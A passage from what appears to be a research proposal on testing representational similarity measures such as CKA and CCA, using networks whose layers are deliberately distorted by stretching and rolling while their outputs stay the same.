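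We could therefore train one group of networks to compute whether $p_1$ and $p_2$ have the same sign, and another to compute whether $p_1$ is larger than $p_2$. We would keep only networks whose chosen layer is injective on the test inputs, so that a measure can't distinguish the groups by which inputs the layer merges. Then we would distort the layer in copies of the first group, adding the inverse map afterwards so that their outputs stay the same. A measure passes at a given level of distortion if it gives a higher similarity score to a network and its distorted copy than to the same network and an undistorted one from the other group.

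We would record how much stretching and how much rolling each measure tolerates before it fails. A measure invariant to all bijections would give every pair the same score, so it would fail even without distortion. CKA might fail after a modest stretch that does not affect CCA. If a measure still separated the two groups after large distortions of both kinds, that would be good evidence that it detects the computation and not just the shape of the sheet.

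This test treats networks with the same outputs as doing the same computation, which defenders of CKA may reject. We should therefore also record how quickly a new layer learns from each distorted representation, and what a linear classifier can extract from it. A fourfold stretch gives one coordinate 16 times the variance of the other, so gradient descent learns from the two at very different speeds, but a linear classifier can still make all the same distinctions. Bending the sheet through almost a full turn lets a linear classifier separate the middle from the two ends, which it could not do when the sheet was flat. Comparing each measure's scores with these effects would show which measure suits a researcher who cares about outputs, learning speed or what a linear classifier can extract.

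In a related case from Shi and colleagues, training produces the distortion. They prove, in a simplified model with a finite set of inputs, that learners trained on two different objectives can learn the same relationships but represent them with different distances. With about 17 billion training examples, 94 of 96 pairs of learners agreed on the order of all distances among eight test inputs. The sizes of the distances still differed, and more data would not change that. These learners would count as the same under a rank-based measure but not under CKA, even though the function relating their distances is known exactly.

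The graded test could also include learned alignment maps. We would fit each map to inputs from one part of the square and test it on the rest. Because we know the true diffeomorphism, we could measure how far the learned map is from it, as well as how closely the activations match. Fitting the same map to shuffled pairs would show how much of its success comes from flexibility alone.
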